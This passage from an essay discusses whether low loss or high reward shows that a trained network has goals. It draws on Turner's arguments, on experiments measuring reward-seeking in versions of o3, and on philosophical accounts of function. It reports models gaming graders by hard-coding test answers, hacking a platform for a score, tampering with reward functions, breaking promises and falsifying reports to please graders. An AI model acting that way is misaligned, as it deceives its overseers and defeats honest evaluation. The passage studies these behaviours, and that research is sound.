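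Low loss could be evidence that a network has goals even if it isn't proof. By Bayes's theorem, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more often networks with goals reach a low loss than networks without them. Suppose that 10% of the networks that training might produce have low loss as a goal. If 60% of those and 60% of the others reach a certain loss, then learning that a network has reached it leaves the probability that it has this goal at 10%. If the figures are 90% and 10% instead, the probability rises to 50%. In the lamp example, low loss is no evidence of goals, because the clerk who calculates expected losses and the inspector with a card have exactly the same risk.

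Repairing the argument therefore requires a reason to think that networks with low loss tend to have goals. Perhaps selection favors networks that pursue low loss or high reward, or perhaps nothing can do hard tasks well without pursuing goals. Alternatively, one could say that a network has a goal whenever attributing the goal to it helps predict its behavior.

### How a reward differs from a supervised loss

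The claim about selection is weak for *supervised* learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. A classifier's answer can't change what is in a picture, so a seabass classifier that wants a low loss gives the same answers as one that only estimates whether the picture shows a seabass.

The claim is stronger for reinforcement learning. Developers of language models usually begin with supervised learning, in which the model predicts the next word of existing texts. They then have the model write answers or carry out tasks, and a *grader*, often an automatic check such as a set of tests for code, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The reward measures how good the attempt was but doesn't specify what the model should have done instead.

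Suppose a network chooses between two acts and gives the correct one a probability p of 0.01. A number θ inside the network sets this probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In supervised learning with the usual loss, −ln p, each example raises θ by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 here.

In reinforcement learning, the network picks an act at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose the reward is 1 for the correct act and 0 for the other. A common family of methods, called *policy gradients*, makes an act more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The average push on θ is then

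p · (1 − p) = 0.0099

which is a hundredth of the supervised push. Until the network happens to try the correct act, there is no push at all, and the chance that it has not done so after 100 attempts is 37%.

The behavior a reward strengthens depends heavily on what the network already does. A reward can also come after a long series of acts, so training can strengthen an early act because of what it made possible later.

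### Turner's claim that reward is not the aim

Alex Turner, who later urged researchers not to call trained policies agents, argued in 2022 that a trained policy does not, in general, pursue reward. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes them more likely to do it again. But the reward mostly strengthens thoughts about pizza and friends. It makes the person more inclined to pursue reward itself only if they were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

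Turner also imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen the computations that recognize and pick up trash. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and can press it. If its decisions so far have all been about trash, it isn't clear why it would want to press the button.

Turner meant a *reward optimizer*, a system that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. He accepted that training could produce one but saw no strong reason to expect it. Theorems guarantee that some methods will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the learner tries every act often enough. A person who learned this way, trying cocaine along with everything else, would have to end up crossing the world for it. Real systems, like people, leave most acts untried, so the guarantee doesn't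 apply to them.

The idea was not entirely new. Eric Drexler had written in 2019 that rewards guide training and are not a source of value to the system being trained. One of Hubinger's co-authors thought their paper on learned optimizers already contained the basic point.

Other commenters thought Turner underestimated selection. One argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favor the first policy. Its advantage depends on how often the two policies lead to different acts. Suppose that in 95 of 100 tasks the grader rewards completing the task, and in the other 5 it rewards only a shortcut. A model that always completes the task earns 95 points, and a model that pursues reward earns 100. If the grader never made such mistakes, both would earn 100, and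 selection could not favor either.

The commenter's opponents replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide early in training, the model may develop the goal of completing the task before it encounters a case where they diverge. If it also understands its situation by then, it may avoid acts that would change that goal.

Turner limited his essay to policy gradients, and another commenter asked about Q-learning. Reward is much closer to being an aim in Q-learning, because the system takes the act with the highest estimated future reward. But even a frozen Q-learning network will keep using its old estimates if the developers change the rewards.

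The essay that described researchers as the agents who pursue high reward restated Turner's claim more cautiously, as the claim that policies trained by current methods do not necessarily act to maximize reward. This version is hard to dispute, and it leaves open what future methods might produce. In the essay's example, aliens train a human and score the human's performance. The human is unlikely to value the score for its own sake but might still try hard to raise it in order to deceive the aliens into ending the training, which is something they never rewarded.

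### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

By the mid-2020s, language models often earned rewards in ways their developers did not intend, such as by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. This is called *reward hacking*, and people asked Turner whether it refuted him.

In a later essay, Turner replied that the term covers two things. A model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended solution to the task, which he calls *specification gaming*. A reward optimizer tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. His claim was only about reward optimization. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually led Claude toward altering its own reward function, and it did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

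Turner withdrew his argument that a network cannot come to value reward early in training because it does not yet know what reward is. A language model has read about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue them before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it.

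Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws the line elsewhere. For him, reward hacking is taking unintended acts that lead to high reward, and *reward-seeking* is reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly. Either can occur without the other:

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended act | A model concludes that writing in the expected answers will score higher, and does so | A program in a boat-racing game circles to collect points and never finishes |
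| Intended act | A model decides not to write in the answers because a grader would probably notice | A model solves the problem without considering the grader |

The lower left cell matters most here. A model in that cell behaves well and gets a high reward, and its record looks the same as that of a model in the cell beside it. But the two models would act differently if they thought no grader was present.

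Meinke thinks models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models hacked into the Hugging Face platform to get a high score. Training had presumably never rewarded that act, so the models must have learned something broader than a list of rewarded acts. This is a good reason to look for a motive, although a habit of getting around obstacles could produce the same act without any interest in the grader.

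### Teaching a model what its grader wants

An experiment can separate these explanations by changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used several checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

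The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the grader's preferences as established fact. They could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. The documents described what graders reward but not how AI models respond, because a model that read about other models obeying graders might simply have imitated them.

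Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to identify its goal. If documents say that graders prefer a certain style of code and the model begins to use it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style and concluded that the leadership must approve of it.

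Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and that another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On a set of short programming tasks, each model's gaps favored the party it was trained to please.

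For the o3 versions, the researchers averaged results over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader generally rose from early to late versions. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and a fictional European law, the results changed little.

Another test involved behavior more important than the use of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

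| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. It also describes two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to reward-hack. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one point of style rose from 33 to 86 points. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, and Redwood had already judged that it learned to hack less thoroughly.

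These results are evidence about the late version of the network itself. Nobody rewarded either copy for breaking or keeping promises after the documents arrived. The copies behaved differently because they had learned different things about the grader, so something in the network must connect beliefs about the grader to acts, and the lamp inspector's card has nothing that does this.

The comparison between early and late versions suggests that reinforcement learning created or strengthened the connection. But the comparison covers only one training run, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. High reward therefore doesn't always come with reward-seeking, at least as this method measures it.

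The experiment also doesn't settle the model's final aim, because Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid modification. They treat reward-seeking as something a model can do in some kinds of situations and not others, and most of their tests involve coding. The results also would not meet Turner's standard for showing that he was wrong, which requires a system that also interferes with the reward signal itself. So Turner could be right about reward optimization even if late versions of o3 care far too much about graders.

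A commenter on the LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* wondered whether the method works only because developers have not yet used it in training. Models that often encountered it might learn to distrust documents as they now distrust prompts.

Other evidence comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents, without mentioning it in writing, whether its training environment is easy to exploit. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. This is close to the evidence required for the claim about selection, because it suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward, so training would tend to preserve it.

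### When training favors reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework could help explain why reward-seeking grew during the o3 run, if it did. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

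A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which Frank applied to learning algorithms in general. In its simplest form, the equation says that selection changes the average level of a trait by

Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the trait tends to occur with high rewards. Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Twenty of them mention a grader and earn 0.7 on average, while the other 80 earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.032, so if each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention a grader rises by 5.9 points, from 20% to 25.9%.

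This calculation doesn't depend on why those answers earned more. Mentioning the grader may have helped the model, or the model may mention graders mostly when the question is easy. In the second case, the trait spreads without contributing to the reward, which is why the paper calls this hitchhiking.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They ensured that each feature's score could change only through selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature became more or less common, but not with exactly how much. The researchers did not need to know what the features meant, so the equation can predict which features will spread without showing whether any of them is a goal.

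A simplified case shows why variety might favor reward-seeking. A model has one special strategy for each environment and one general strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each special one. Training runs for 100 rounds, each in one environment, and each round increases the weight of every strategy that works in that environment by 10%.

| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of the general strategy compared with each special one |
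|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 |

Each special strategy grows only in its own environment, while the general one grows in every round. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship in its own toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant.

"Do what the developers intended" is also a general strategy, like "Do what the grader rewards". It works in every environment with a good grader, and the table would look the same for it. Which strategy wins depends on how often the grader makes mistakes and how common each strategy was at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes this dependence on the starting point. Strategies that a model already uses get more chances to earn rewards, so small initial advantages can grow, and models with the same reward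 can end up thinking in different ways.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the same selection could favor motives close to reward-seeking. A model might care about whether its behavior survives training rather than about its score on the current task. As long as the behavior that scores well is also the behavior that survives, both motives lead to the same reward, but they carry different risks.

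This research makes the claim about selection more plausible for models trained with long and varied reinforcement learning. A developer could use it to decide which training runs to worry about. But van der Weij and colleagues' framework applies to whatever trait someone chooses to measure. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular network seeks reward still has to test that network, as Højmark and colleagues did.

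### Tasks that seem to require goals

Another way to repair the argument starts from the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model has to fix a large program in 50 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of going wrong in a way nobody foresaw. A system that follows a fixed list of steps will succeed with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but one that checks each result and repeats failed steps can succeed almost every time. If a model usually completes such tasks, we can be fairly sure that its actions depend on the results of its earlier actions.

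A network whose steps depend on results does not necessarily have a goal, since the steps of a short program with the instruction "if the step failed, try again" also depend on results. A goal-directed network would need to choose its steps because they lead to a working program, and choose other steps if they stopped leading there. For the repaired argument to succeed, networks of a similar size without this ability would also have to be unable to reach the same low loss.

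Nobody has proved in general that low loss is evidence that a network has goals. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about the information a policy contains, not its goals. The bean-bag network adapted to new costs without comparing options. The Sokoban network did form plans, but researchers learned this from its internal activity, not its reward.

Still, the repair has some force. Memorized responses and simple habits fail more often as tasks become longer and less like anything in the training data, so a network that represents outcomes and works toward them is more likely to perform well on such tasks. Reliable success at long, unfamiliar projects is therefore considerable evidence of goals, even though low loss on the 26 lamp counts is not.

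When low loss is evidence that a network has goals, those goals are usually about the task. A model that fixes programs well may aim to produce working programs, satisfy users or pass tests. Højmark and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a network for collecting a coin that they always placed at the right-hand end of a game level. The network learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. It performed excellently during training, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that its goal was to get coins or reward.

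Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture. It probably had no goal. In both cases, the researchers had to change something that had stayed constant during training to find out what each network was responding to.

### Attributing a goal because it predicts

Someone who follows Dennett can ask whether attributing a goal to the network improves predictions, without settling what is inside it. Attributing a goal did not improve predictions about the lamp-sorting machine, which a simple cut-off describes. No rule that short describes a language model, so attributing a goal to one could help more.

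The promise experiment allows a rough test. Suppose an observer must predict whether a model will break its promise, with equal numbers of trials from the two copies. The observer could use any of three descriptions:

| Description of the model | Correct predictions, early version | Correct predictions, late version |
|---|---|---|
| It does what it believes the grader rewards | 58% | 89% |
| It keeps its promises | 68% | 52% |
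| It completes its task at any cost | 32% | 48% |

The observer does better with the early version by expecting it to keep its promises. For the late version, attributing a desire to please the grader works much better than either alternative. By Dennett's standard, this is a good reason to say the late version has that desire, at least in situations like these.

The observer could not have produced this table from the level of reward alone. Both versions came from the same run, and a late version that cared only about completing tasks could also have earned high rewards. Attributing an aim to the model became useful when the researchers put it in situations where the candidate aims led to different acts.

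Saying that a network "wants low loss" often predicts very little. On inputs like those in training, it predicts only that the network will do what gives a low loss, which we already knew. In a new situation, someone has to decide what the loss would be, and it may differ depending on whether they measure a grader's approval, a user's satisfaction or task completion.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models in smaller units called *cognitive patterns*. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences what the model does and may be active only in some contexts. Training can make a pattern more or less influential. A model could have one pattern that checks what a grader wants during coding tasks and another that makes it kind in conversation, without having a single goal. This description fits Højmark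 and colleagues' decision to measure reward-seeking for one kind of input at a time, and it might predict a model's behavior better than attributing to it an all-purpose desire for reward.

### Goals from a history of selection

Some philosophers identify a system's goals by its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into theories on which a thing's function is, roughly, the effect for which selection preserved things of its kind. A heart can have this function without representing blood or survival.

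Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to learning. A bird that gets sick after eating a butterfly learns to avoid others that look like it. An internal state that signals the butterfly's presence now controls the bird's movements, and it came to do so because of what it signals. For Dretske, this history is part of what makes the movements something the bird does for a reason.

A trained network's weights have their present values because earlier outputs led to lower losses or higher rewards. On a selected-function view, the network can therefore have a goal even if it doesn't search or calculate loss when it runs.

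Patrick Butlin develops this view in his work on machine learning, functions and goals. He argues that supervised learning and reinforcement learning systems both meet Dretske's conditions, since both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But supervised learning only improves the response to each input. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to how an output changes later inputs, so the system learns to use those effects to do well over a whole episode. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not.

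By this standard, the seabass classifier is not an agent. The Sokoban network is an agent, because training strengthened pushes that helped only several moves later. A language model would not be an agent while it could only predict text, but it would become one during reinforcement learning. The single number that came to favor cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is a harder case. The outer process kept it because of its later benefits, but it takes no inputs, so it does not respond selectively to anything.

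This view requires less of the network than the other repairs do. Selection must have preserved the network's behavior because of certain effects, and developers can check much of this in their training records. The view also explains how a network can fail at its goal, as a diseased heart can fail to pump.

It is hard to say what the goal is. Frogs snap at flies but also at other small dark things that move, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies or small dark things. The coin experiment raises the same problem in a simpler form. In every training level, running right led to the coin, so the network's history fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of running right. Likewise, if a grader rewards honest answers throughout training, the answers that selection preserves are both honest and pleasing to the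 grader.

We also can't predict much about what a network will do next from its training history. The early and late versions of o3 came from the same reinforcement learning run, and both would count as agents on Butlin's view, but one was far more likely to break a promise to satisfy a grader.

The selected-function view also makes a network's goals depend on how it got its weights, which cannot be determined from its loss. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact physical copy of him with none of his past. Similarly, suppose someone fills in a network's weights at random and, by luck, gets the same numbers that training gave another network. The two networks have the same output and the same loss on every input, but on this view only the trained one has a goal. Low loss is then evidence of a goal only because networks with low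 loss almost always come from training, so an observer who already has the training records learns nothing more about the goal from the loss.
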